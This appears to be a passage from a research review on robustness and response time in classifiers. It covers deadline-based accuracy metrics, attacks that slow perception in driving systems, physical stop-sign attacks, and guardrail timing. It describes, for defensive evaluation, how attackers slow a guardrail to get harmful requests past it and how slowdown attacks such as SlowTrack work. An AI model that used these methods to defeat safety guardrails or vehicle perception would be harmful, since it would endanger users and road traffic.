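An alarm on unusual response times removes the need for a fixed limit, but ordinary hard inputs can also set it off. In the earlier example, half of all inputs were attacked, so an answer after 20 readings meant a 91% chance of an attack. If only one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the chance of an attack after the same delay is about 1%.

Repeated delays are stronger evidence of an attack than a single delay. If an attacker alters every input and the readings for different inputs are independent, three delayed answers in a row raise the chance of an attack to nearly 50%. This supports a proposal by Hong and colleagues to flag users whose inputs skip the early exits unusually often. An attacker could respond by spreading the inputs over many accounts.

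Gu and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb got past three types of text-based detector at least 98% of the time.

When time runs out, a system can also fall back on a safe default, such as asking a person, instead of guessing. If the sign classifier with a lead of 12 did this after 25 readings, very few of its own answers would be wrong at p = 0.6, but it would leave 89% of the attacked signs and 18% of the clean ones undecided. An attacker could then stop the service just by triggering the default.

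Choosing a default is especially difficult for a guardrail. If the guardrail allows requests when time runs out, an attacker can slow it down to get a harmful request through. If it blocks them, the attacker can slow it down so that requests from honest users who share the guardrail are blocked too.

A defence against GateDrain shows how large this tradeoff can be. It limits how many images untrusted users can send to the cloud, and the device's smaller model classifies the rest. In a simulated flood of requests from many fake accounts, the delay exceeded by only 1% of honest users' requests fell from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the cloud turned away 52.1% of the images from honest users who hadn't logged in, up from 2.8%, and accuracy for all honest users fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

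## How should accuracy and response time be measured together?

Separate figures for robust accuracy and delay can mislead, because an attack may leave most of a classifier's answers right but make them arrive too late to use. For a system with a deadline, the useful figure is the share of attacked inputs that get a right answer in time:

accuracy by deadline T = (right answers given no later than T) / (all attacked inputs)

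An answer that arrives after the deadline counts as no answer, even if it is right. Calculating robust accuracy this way for a range of deadlines gives a curve of robust accuracy against response time. Like any figure for robust accuracy, the curve applies only to the stated attack and perturbation size.

### Nine votes or a lead of four?

In the stop-sign example, one classifier waits until one class leads by four readings. A second always takes nine readings and goes with the majority. Without a deadline, the first is more accurate when each reading is more likely than not to favour the right class (p > 0.5). It is right in 99.6% of cases at p = 0.8 and 83.5% at p = 0.6, compared with 98.0% and 73.3% for the second. At p = 0.4 the second is more accurate, at 26.7% compared with 16.5%.

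Now suppose the classifier must answer within nine readings. The table adds a third rule, which waits for a lead of four but chooses whichever class is ahead if no class has reached that lead by the ninth reading.

| Rule | p | Right in time (%) | Wrong in time (%) | No answer in time (%) | Mean readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine votes | 0.8 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 9 |
| Nine votes | 0.6 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 0 | 9 |
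| Nine votes | 0.4 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 0 | 9 |
| Lead of four | 0.8 | 81.9 | 0.3 | 17.8 | 6.6 |
| Lead of four | 0.6 | 35.9 | 7.1 | 57.1 | 13.4 |
| Lead of four | 0.4 | 7.1 | 35.9 | 57.1 | 13.4 |
| Lead of four, capped at nine | 0.8 | 98.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Lead of four, capped at nine | 0.6 | 73.3 | 26.7 | 0 | 7.7 |
| Lead of four, capped at nine | 0.4 | 26.7 | 73.3 | 0 | 7.7 |

At p = 0.6, the deadline cuts the accuracy of the uncapped lead-of-four rule from 83.5% to 35.9%. Only 43% of its answers arrive in time, though 83.5% of those are still right. The rule would need a deadline of 24 readings to be more accurate than a majority of nine votes.

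The mean response time doesn't show how many answers come late. On clean signs, the lead of four takes 6.6 readings on average but misses the nine-reading deadline on 18% of them. At p = 0.6, half of its answers come within 10 readings, but about one in twenty takes 34 or more.

Capping the lead-of-four rule solves the problem here. The capped rule matches the accuracy of nine votes to within a tenth of a point and usually needs fewer readings. But at p = 0.4, the uncapped rule may be better for a system that can act safely without an answer, because it gives half as many wrong answers. Researchers should therefore report wrong and missing answers separately.

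Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the median, 95th and 99th percentiles of response time. They also recommend reporting the increase in missed deadlines as a difference instead of a ratio. A well-built real-time system misses almost no deadlines without an attack, and dividing by a number close to zero can make a small effect look large. For the uncapped lead of four at p = 0.6, the difference is 39 percentage points. They also suggest recording how late answers are when they miss the deadline and how many deadlines the system misses in a row.

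### Passes, tokens, operations and seconds

Deadlines are set in seconds, but researchers often count forward passes, steps, tokens or arithmetic operations, which don't depend on the speed of a particular computer. Ranking classifiers by these counts can give a different order from ranking them by response time in seconds.

A defence that needs fewer passes can still slow its network more, as two of the defences that Croce and colleagues re-measured show. One lowers confidence in the first answer. It needs 21 forward and 20 backward passes (the backward passes compute gradients) and took 46 times as long as its underlying network. The other corrects the activity of each layer. It needs only 5 forward and 4 backward passes but took 59 times as long as its underlying network, probably in large part because it also has to compress and reconstruct each layer's activity.

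Counting arithmetic operations, usually called FLOPs, isn't a reliable way to measure response time either. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on convolutional layers and found that layers with the same number of operations can take different times to run. One reason, according to *The Framework Tax* (2023), is that hardware can carry out some operations in parallel more easily than others. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compared three versions of the Transformer, the design behind most language models, and found that their ranking could reverse depending on how efficiency was measured.

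Differences can be just as large within one system. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that floods an object detector with false candidate objects. The attack increased the number of candidates about 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, but increased the total delay only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

The number of passes is least useful for predicting delay when the passes can run in parallel. Suppose one pass takes 5 milliseconds and each reading comes from a fresh random copy of the network. Nine votes take 45 milliseconds one after another, but little more than 5 on hardware that can run all nine copies at once. Stopping at a lead of four, with readings taken one at a time, averages 33 milliseconds on clean signs, so it uses fewer passes on average than the nine parallel votes but takes longer. A designer with spare hardware can run these readings in parallel too, but will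 then compute some that the stopping rule turns out not to need.

Recurrent steps and written reasoning offer no such exchange, because each step needs the result of the one before. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) clean many copies of an image, each with 1,500 small, partly random changes, and average the classifier's outputs. Extra processors can handle the copies in parallel, but the changes to each copy must be made in order, so at one millisecond per change the answer would still take at least 1.5 seconds.

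A token count alone doesn't determine response time, because the time per token depends on the model and on how busy the server is. A thousand tokens take 10 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 50 seconds at 20. Response time can be measured directly in seconds, but a measurement on one machine may not apply to another. It is therefore sensible to report seconds on named hardware, together with the total computation and the part of it that has to run in sequence.

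### What a fair test requires

Researchers have to rerun the attack at every time budget, because a perturbation prepared against the last step may not fool an earlier one. Among the equilibrium networks, for example, one early step looked twice as robust as the last until Yang and colleagues attacked it properly. Hill and colleagues reran their attack for each number of cleaning steps, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. There was almost no robustness up to 100 steps, after which it increased gradually and levelled off at around 2,000.

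Part of the gain this curve shows from longer cleaning may come from a weaker attack. To compute gradients, the attack treated the cleaning as if it left the image unchanged, and Croce and colleagues warn that this shortcut can make attacks weaker against defences with many iterations.

The attacker must also know the stopping rule and the deadline. In the table, the attack that lowers p to 0.6 defeats the uncapped lead of four mainly by making its answers late. An attack designed only to cause errors might miss the chance to cause such delays. Conversely, DeepSloth's efficacy measure tracks computation but not whether the answer is right. A thorough test would run one attack aimed at errors and another aimed at delay, and count an input as safe only if the classifier answers it correctly and in time under both.

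Studies should also report how much computation the attacker used. Hill and colleagues averaged only 7 random copies per gradient for their curve, which they say made its accuracies slightly higher than those in their full tests. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting the computation used once to prepare an attack separately from the computation used for each attempt, and counting failed attempts.

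Extra response time is justified only if a network that answers in one pass could not do better with the same computation. Hill and colleagues report 54.9% robust accuracy and 84.1% clean accuracy with 1,500 cleaning steps. They also list two adversarially trained networks that reached 56.4% and 62.5% under PGD in a single pass, both with higher clean accuracy. The attacks differ, so the comparison is approximate. The cleaning method can protect an existing classifier without retraining it, but for a new system, a better-trained one-pass network looks preferable.

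A matched undefended network is also useful because it shows how much the defence lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel (2026) argues in *VanillaBench* that robustness papers usually leave this out. He compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a related design and found average losses of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points.

Public leaderboards help little with these comparisons. According to Croce and colleagues, RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers, those that run an optimisation while answering, and those that give the attacker no usable gradient. Many step-by-step classifiers fall into at least one of these groups.

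### Repeated tries against a random classifier

Chance errors make a stochastic classifier harder to score. Hill and colleagues found many images whose label varied when they averaged about 10 copies but was consistently right with about 150. They argue that an evaluator should use enough copies to find the classifier's average answer before declaring an attack successful. This is fair only if the deployed classifier also averages that many copies. Otherwise, chance errors are part of its performance, and evaluators should measure how often they happen over many runs.

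An attacker may need only one such error. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, consider someone who submits the same image again and again. If the classifier is right with probability p on each independent try, then

chance of being right on all N tries = p^N

If the lead-of-four rule draws its readings from fresh internal randomness, its 83.5% accuracy at p = 0.6 gives it only a 16% chance of being right ten times in a row.

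Average accuracy doesn't show how likely a classifier is to fail over repeated tries. Suppose one classifier always fails on 10% of attacked images and never on the others, while another has a 10% chance of failing on any image each time it tries. Both have 90% accuracy on a single try. After 20 tries per image, the first has been right every time on 90% of images, but the second on only about 12%. Evaluators therefore need the error rate for each image as well as the overall average.

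Lucas and colleagues confirmed the effect on CIFAR-10 by comparing randomized smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise for every answer, so that repeating an image always gives the same result. The random version's accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, even with 100 noisy copies per answer, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed the same.

They conclude that designers should avoid randomness where they can. Under PGD, fixed and random smoothing were about equally robust once each answer used around five copies. But for a diffusion-purification defence, reusing the same noise lowered measured robust accuracy from 88% to 67%. Some of that gap may come from fresh noise misdirecting the attack, but the gap is too large to ignore. Fixed noise also gives no protection against an attacker who changes the image slightly between tries.

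### People and networks against the clock

Psychologists have a well-developed way of measuring accuracy at a set response time. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) used it in *SATBench* to compare people with neural networks. Their 148 participants sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, truck and oven. They had to respond within 200 milliseconds of a beep, which sounded 500, 900, 1,100, 1,300 or 1,500 milliseconds after the image appeared.

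The beep tells people when to answer. This matters because people who choose when to answer take longer on harder images, so their slow answers may be less accurate even if extra time helps with any given image. A classifier with a stopping rule has the same problem, and evaluators can likewise solve it by forcing an answer at each of several deadlines.

When a participant missed the deadline, Subramanian and colleagues filled in a random category. A random guess is right one time in 16, so this method is slightly more generous than counting a late answer as no answer.

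SATBench tested four kinds of network at five steps each, using early exits, repeated processing or layers that pass on partial results. People became steadily more accurate with more time to respond. Networks that pass on partial results matched them best, while an early-exit network hardly improved after its first exit. The images included noisy and blurred versions but no adversarial perturbations, so SATBench provides a method for measuring robust accuracy over time but no results under attack.

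Its unit of time for the networks is also questionable. *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks*, the later journal version, treats steps and FLOPs as interchangeable because their correlation was between 0.70 and 0.96. But over five steps, any running total that never falls has a correlation of at least 0.71 with the step number, even if it rises in a single jump. The lowest correlations, 0.70 and 0.72, are therefore no evidence that the steps took similar amounts of computation.

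### Benchmarks that report both

Some recent benchmarks report robustness and delay together, mostly for guardrails. *SoK* (2025) compares guardrails by attack success, added delay, memory use and interference with ordinary requests. A guardrail that reasons before judging the request had the lowest average attack success rate, 13.5%. *SoK* measures delay only on ordinary prompts, so its figures don't show how long a guardrail takes under attack.

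*HE-Guardrail* (2026), which tests a guardrail for encrypted text, uses the same framework and also counts how many attacks pass the guardrail. A low attack success rate can mislead without this count, because the protected model may refuse a harmful request that the guardrail let through.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) covers AI agents that act in a physical environment. It reports how often a malicious instruction gets past the guardrail, how often the harm then happens, and how often the guardrail blocks a safe instruction. It measures delay as the average time per task with the guardrail divided by the average without it. A ratio of 1.2 could mean that every task takes 20% longer or that a few tasks take many times longer, and tasks might miss a deadline only in the second case.

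*MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025) sets stricter timing rules for vehicle hardware but tests without an attacker. For driving tasks, it reports the time within which the system gives 99.9% of its answers, and it requires nearly the full accuracy of a reference model. At 15 images per second, the remaining 0.1% amounts to about one slower answer every 67 seconds. Accuracy and timing are measured in separate runs, so the results can't show whether the slow answers are also the wrong ones, as they often would be for a step-by-step classifier.

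A defence can also restore speed without restoring accuracy. Gu and colleagues describe TrackShield, which limits how much work a vehicle's object tracker accepts. Under one attack, TrackShield cut the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline from 100% to 0.7%, but the tracker did not regain its accuracy.

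## How much delay can a driving system afford?

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second. How much delay it can afford depends on how far ahead it first sees a hazard and how much of that distance it needs for braking:

available delay = (detection distance − braking distance) / speed

The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the speed and a the deceleration. With hard braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 75 metres to stop. If a stopped lorry first comes into view at 100 metres, the car has 25 metres, or 0.83 seconds, in which to recognise the lorry, plan a response and apply the brakes. With gentler braking at 3.4 m/s², it needs 132 metres and would hit the lorry even if it braked immediately.

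The delays in the table are illustrative and were not measured in a car. The last column gives the car's speed when it reaches the obstacle, assuming it could have stopped just in time without the delay.

| Cause of the delay | Delay | Distance at 30 m/s | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a second of extra processing | 0.1 s | 3 m | 22 km/h |
| 25 dropout passes in sequence, 10 ms each | 0.25 s | 7.5 m | 34 km/h |
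| A purified answer, as in the earlier example | 0.9 s | 27 m | 65 km/h |
| A slower purification | 5.5 s | 165 m | 108 km/h |

The car's speed when it reaches the obstacle grows with the square root of the delay, so even the first tenth of a second matters. A full robustness certificate takes too long to compute while driving. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph, and the car would travel 3.3 kilometres in that time.

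UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes it, says these systems control a vehicle for extended periods without further commands from the driver. The 2021 text on the legal database Lexploria requires a minimum time gap to the car ahead that rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. If both cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, they avoid a collision as long as the second car starts braking within that time after the first. At 60 km/h, 25 sequential passes would use about a sixth of that time. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the second car manages only 6 m/s², the available time falls to about 1.25 seconds.

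Where UN R157 has no specific rule for avoiding a collision, its standard is what "a competent and careful human driver" could achieve. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists an adopted amendment that raises the top speed to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 9 metres in a quarter of a second.

Ordinary camera perception can be much faster than this. Gu and colleagues describe tests on the Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer for robots and vehicles, in which tracking objects between frames took 3.27 milliseconds. The researchers used deadlines of 33 and 50 milliseconds, in which a car moving at 30 m/s travels about 1 and 1.5 metres. Gu and colleagues caution that no single deadline suits every vehicle, because the acceptable delay also depends on the sensors, the braking distance and how the car reacts.

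### Scoring an answer when it arrives

By the time a detector has finished processing a camera frame, the objects in it have moved. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) measured this effect in *Towards Streaming Perception*, using driving video at 30 frames per second. At every frame, they compared the detector's most recent finished output with the objects' positions at that moment. They scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and draws more accurate boxes around them.

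| System | Time per frame | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, scored on the frame it processed | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Same detector, scored when the answer arrives | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, scored on arrival | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Best single detector, scored on arrival | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| With better timing | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| With better timing and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Slower detector with timing and forecasting | 93 ms | 17.8 |

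The best detector was neither the most accurate nor the fastest. The fastest kept up with the camera but missed too many objects, and the most accurate was so slow that it reported where objects had been 0.7 seconds earlier. Even in a simulation with unlimited graphics processors, the best system scored only 20.3.

A detector can sometimes produce more current output by waiting for the next frame. Suppose it takes 50 milliseconds to process a frame and finishes halfway between two frames. If it immediately starts on the latest frame, which is already 17 milliseconds old, its next output will be 67 milliseconds out of date when it arrives. Waiting 17 milliseconds for a new frame reduces that to 50 milliseconds.

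Forecasting uses an object's past movement to estimate where it is now. This compensates for some of the delay, so a slower and more accurate detector became the best choice once Li and colleagues added forecasting. They timed everything on a desktop graphics card, so the best speed will differ on other hardware. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) points out that the task becomes much easier once a detector finishes each frame before the next one arrives. Adding 25 sequential passes to such a detector could easily make it too slow to finish in time.

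A step-by-step classifier may not need to respond as quickly as these scores suggest. A stop sign's position in the image changes as the car approaches, but its label stays the same, so a fast tracker can follow the sign while a slower classifier identifies it. The label is still useful if it arrives before the car has to brake. A pedestrian who steps into the road leaves the classifier much less time.

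### How a car gathers evidence over frames

A tracker links detections of the same object in successive frames. In a common design, it registers an object after H detections in a row and deletes it after R misses in a row. Baidu Apollo, an open driving system, uses H = 4 and R = 6. This simple stopping rule makes a car harder to fool than its detector alone. If an attack hides a sign in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the chance of six misses in a row is one in a million.

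In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether hiding a stop sign from the detector makes a car drive past it. They printed altered signs, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found them. They then reproduced those detection rates in a driving simulator with a tracker, Apollo's planner and a brake controller. The five attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of cases on average, but the simulated car stopped every time at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

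The 71% figure overstates the attack's effect, because by the same calculation the detector missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time. Both figures average over nine distance ranges, and in the five farthest the detector never found the sign, altered or not. Most of the attacks worked poorly at close range, where the car could still react. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and one detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

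Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to focus on the distances between where the detector first sees the sign and where the car must start braking. They also trained the pattern on the mix of image sizes that an approaching car's camera records. The table gives the share of ten simulated runs in which the car passed the stop line.

| Detector | Speed | Original attack (%) | Redesigned attack (%) |
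|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0 | 100 |
| YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0 | 40 |
| YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0 | 100 |
| YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0 | 80 |
| YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0 | 100 |

Combining evidence across frames therefore stops an attack that works only intermittently or only from far away, but a printed pattern that works throughout the approach defeats the tracker. Higher speed helps the attacker because the car has to recognise the sign from farther away, where it is small in the image and easier to hide.

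Gentler braking helps the attacker for the same reason. At 35 mph, one of the original attacks never succeeded when the car could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it succeeded in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with those of Autoware.AI, another driving system.

The simulator dropped detections at random, independently for each frame. Real misses probably come in runs because successive frames look alike, which would make six misses in a row more likely than calculated above. The original attacks might therefore have done somewhat better on a real road.

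### Signs that a car remembers

Cars on sale today may keep a sign in memory much longer than a tracker does. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, showed signs to four recent models from leading brands for 1 to 3 seconds, hid the signs for up to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory while it was hidden and dropped it only after passing its position.

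To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect and remember it. To make the car see a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If there are m such moments, with an independent chance x of success at each, then

chance of hiding a sign = x^m

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x = 50% and five moments, an attack succeeds in hiding a real sign 3% of the time and in planting a false one 97% of the time. This kind of memory is a stopping rule with a very low threshold for "there is a sign" and no way to change that answer until the car has passed. It protects against missed signs but makes false ones more likely.

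Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to published white-box attacks that hide stop signs. The estimated success rate fell from 57% to 7% for one attack and from 87% to 45% for another. An attack that plants a false stop sign had an estimated success rate of 88%.

They also tried three hiding attacks on the four cars, using stop signs and speed-limit signs. They prepared these black-box attacks on two publicly available detectors. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three attempts. The other two worked in all three, and both hid the stop sign from the same car.

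Differences between the cars' detectors probably contribute more to the failures than memory for signs does, since an attack prepared on one network often fails on another. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car that missed the stop sign had such a memory, while the only car without one recognised every attacked stop sign.

The researchers drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave the cars far more chances to detect each sign than they would have in traffic. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at that speed and about 3 seconds at 35 mph. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs made with a black-box attack did consistently fool a commercial car's recognition system in real driving.

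### Attacks that slow a car's perception

A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and a filtering step called non-maximum suppression then compares the boxes and removes duplicates. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes. *Overload* (2023) describes an attack that slows this step by filling the image with ghost objects. Gu and colleagues report that the attack made a single image take up to ten times as long to process.

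*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacks the tracker instead. Its perturbation makes false objects appear in one region of the image for H frames, long enough for the tracker to register them, and then moves to another region. The tracker deletes an object after R frames without a detection, so the perturbation returns to each region just before then. This deletion rule protects a car from brief detection errors, but it also lets the attacker build up many false objects. The attacker needs white-box access to the detector but doesn't need to know the tracker's exact settings.

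The attack slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 454 on average and the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28. Gu and colleagues relate the two numbers with a simple formula. If one stage normally takes a share f of the total time and an attack slows it by a factor A, then

total slowdown = 1 + f(A − 1)

The two averages imply that tracking normally takes about 6% of the pipeline's processing time. Suppose such a pipeline takes 20 milliseconds per frame and has a 33-millisecond deadline. An attack would have to slow the tracker about twelvefold to make the car miss a deadline.

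Ma and colleagues also tested SlowTrack in two simulated driving scenarios with Apollo. They report a crash rate of around 95% in their abstract but 70% in their introduction. In both places they give about 30% for earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues describe later measurements on a Jetson AGX Orin, where the delay was smaller. The tracking stage went from 3 to 140 milliseconds, long enough for a car at 30 m/s to travel 4 metres. The tracker's accuracy score also fell from 57 to 1, so a car under this attack would be in danger even without the delay.

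The physical attacks caused longer delays. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes a projector that casts patterns into the scene and delays perception by 2.5 seconds on average. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 75 metres in that time. According to Gu and colleagues, the simulated car crashed in 97% of runs. They also describe CP-FREEZER, which attacks cars that share sensor data by radio. It raised processing time above 3 seconds per frame and succeeded in every trial on a real test vehicle.

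An independent re-test by Gu and colleagues gives reason to doubt some of the attacks on box filtering. They report that four of the attacks, including Overload, did not carry over to other versions or sizes of the same detector family. They also estimate that no attack could produce enough boxes to use up a budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds if the filtering runs on a graphics processor. On an ordinary processor, one older detector could be delayed by 2 seconds.

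Many newer detectors have no such filtering step, but *TrackFlood* (2026) shows that an attacker can still slow the tracker that runs after them. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, the total time with one common tracker rose by 9% to 47% on the Jetson, but the system still met every 33-millisecond deadline. With changes of up to 32/255, which are much easier to see, processing took up to 13.5 times as long and the system missed every deadline.

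Defences can restore some of the speed. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024) trains detectors against these attacks, taking the hardware into account, and Gu and colleagues report that this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second. Like the time caps discussed earlier, a limit on the number of objects that reach the tracker can also reduce the slowdown, but it can discard real objects. In one TrackFlood test, the limit that nearly removed the slowdown let through only 42% of the real detections.

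### What a car can do while it is undecided

Running passes in parallel is the simplest way to shorten the wait. If a car's computer could run 25 dropout passes at once in 10 milliseconds, the car would travel 0.3 metres during the wait instead of 7.5. A computer that is already processing images from several cameras may not have the capacity for this, though classifying only the part of the image that contains the sign would take less computation.

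The system can also spread the passes over frames, running one random pass on each new frame. Suppose the car first detects a stop sign at 45 metres while driving at 35 mph. With hard braking, it can wait until 20 metres to decide, which gives it 1.6 seconds, or 47 frames at 30 frames per second. With gentle braking, it must decide by 36 metres and gets only 17 frames. Spreading the passes keeps computation at one pass per frame and combines fresh randomness with new views of the sign. A sticker designed for the entire approach could still defeat this method.

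Running extra checks only on doubtful objects saves computation in ordinary traffic. An attack can still exploit two of the weaknesses described earlier, by making the fast detector confidently wrong or by making everything look doubtful. A car could limit the extra checks to a few objects per frame, starting with those it would reach first. It would then need a safe response to the objects it had no time to check.

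One such response is to start braking gently. At 30 m/s, a car that waits one second for an answer and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 105 metres to stop. If it slows at 2 m/s² during that second, it needs 94 metres. If the alarm turns out to be false, it has lost only 7 km/h. A proposal to amend UN Regulation 157 includes a driver model that similarly slows at a comfortable rate in anticipation of a possible emergency. But the car must still be able to brake hard, since a car that can only brake gently has to decide earlier. Braking while undecided also lets an attacker slow the car to a crawl by keeping it undecided.

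A second sensor gives independent evidence only if the same attack can't affect both sensors. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, can detect an object ahead even if a pattern hides it from the camera, but it helps little in reading a printed sign. Gu and colleagues describe a defence that compares a traffic sign with older Street View photographs of the same place and takes a majority vote. It stopped every attack in its own evaluation, but it would presumably reject a genuine new sign too. They also describe SlowLiDAR, an attack that slowed six lidar systems. A car that waits for both sensors can respond only as fast as the slower one.

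The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. Suppose each of two sensors misses 1% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe situations, independently of the other. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a hazard, it misses 0.01% of hazards and brakes falsely in about 2% of safe situations. If it brakes only when both report a hazard, it misses about 2% of hazards and brakes falsely in 0.01% of safe situations.

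### A false stop or a missed hazard?

A missed hazard is usually worse than a false stop, so a car should need less evidence to brake than to keep driving. If missing a hazard is 100 times as harmful as stopping for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds about 1%.

In the stop-sign example, the classifier could answer "stop sign" at a lead of 2 and "speed-limit sign" only at a lead of 6, instead of requiring a lead of 4 for both. Under an attack that lowers p to 0.6, it would miss 5% of stop signs instead of 16.5%. But the car would also stop for 6% of unaltered speed-limit signs instead of 0.4%, and for 42% of attacked ones instead of 16.5%.

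Attackers can exploit a low threshold for braking by triggering a sudden stop, which can cause a rear-end collision on a fast road. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) demonstrates both false alarms and missed obstacles in a driving simulator, using forged data sent to a car that shares its perception with others. The car braked hard on a clear road when the forged data placed a nearby object in its lane, and it hit a real obstacle when the data placed that obstacle outside the lane. Because gentle braking makes false alarms less harmful, a car can start slowing on weak evidence and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger.

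### Tests in a full driving system

The tests of DDDM, S3TA, diffusion purification and randomized smoothing described earlier measured how often the classifier was right and, in some cases, how long it took. None of them included a vehicle or a driving simulator, so they don't show whether a car would have stopped.

Gu and colleagues found no test of a defence against slowdown that followed an attack through several processing stages to a final outcome such as a collision. The evaluation of TrackShield came closest, but it did not include an attack adapted to that defence. In a version that also recognised objects by their appearance, the recognition step alone took nearly 11 seconds under attack, because it ran before TrackShield limited the tracker's workload.

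The 2023 simulator experiment on hidden stop signs could be used to test a step-by-step classifier. Researchers would run the classifier on video of an attacked sign and pass each answer to the simulated car at the time it would really arrive. Keeping the answers in order would preserve the runs of similar errors that random dropping removes. The attacker would have to design the sign to fool both the classifier and the tracker.
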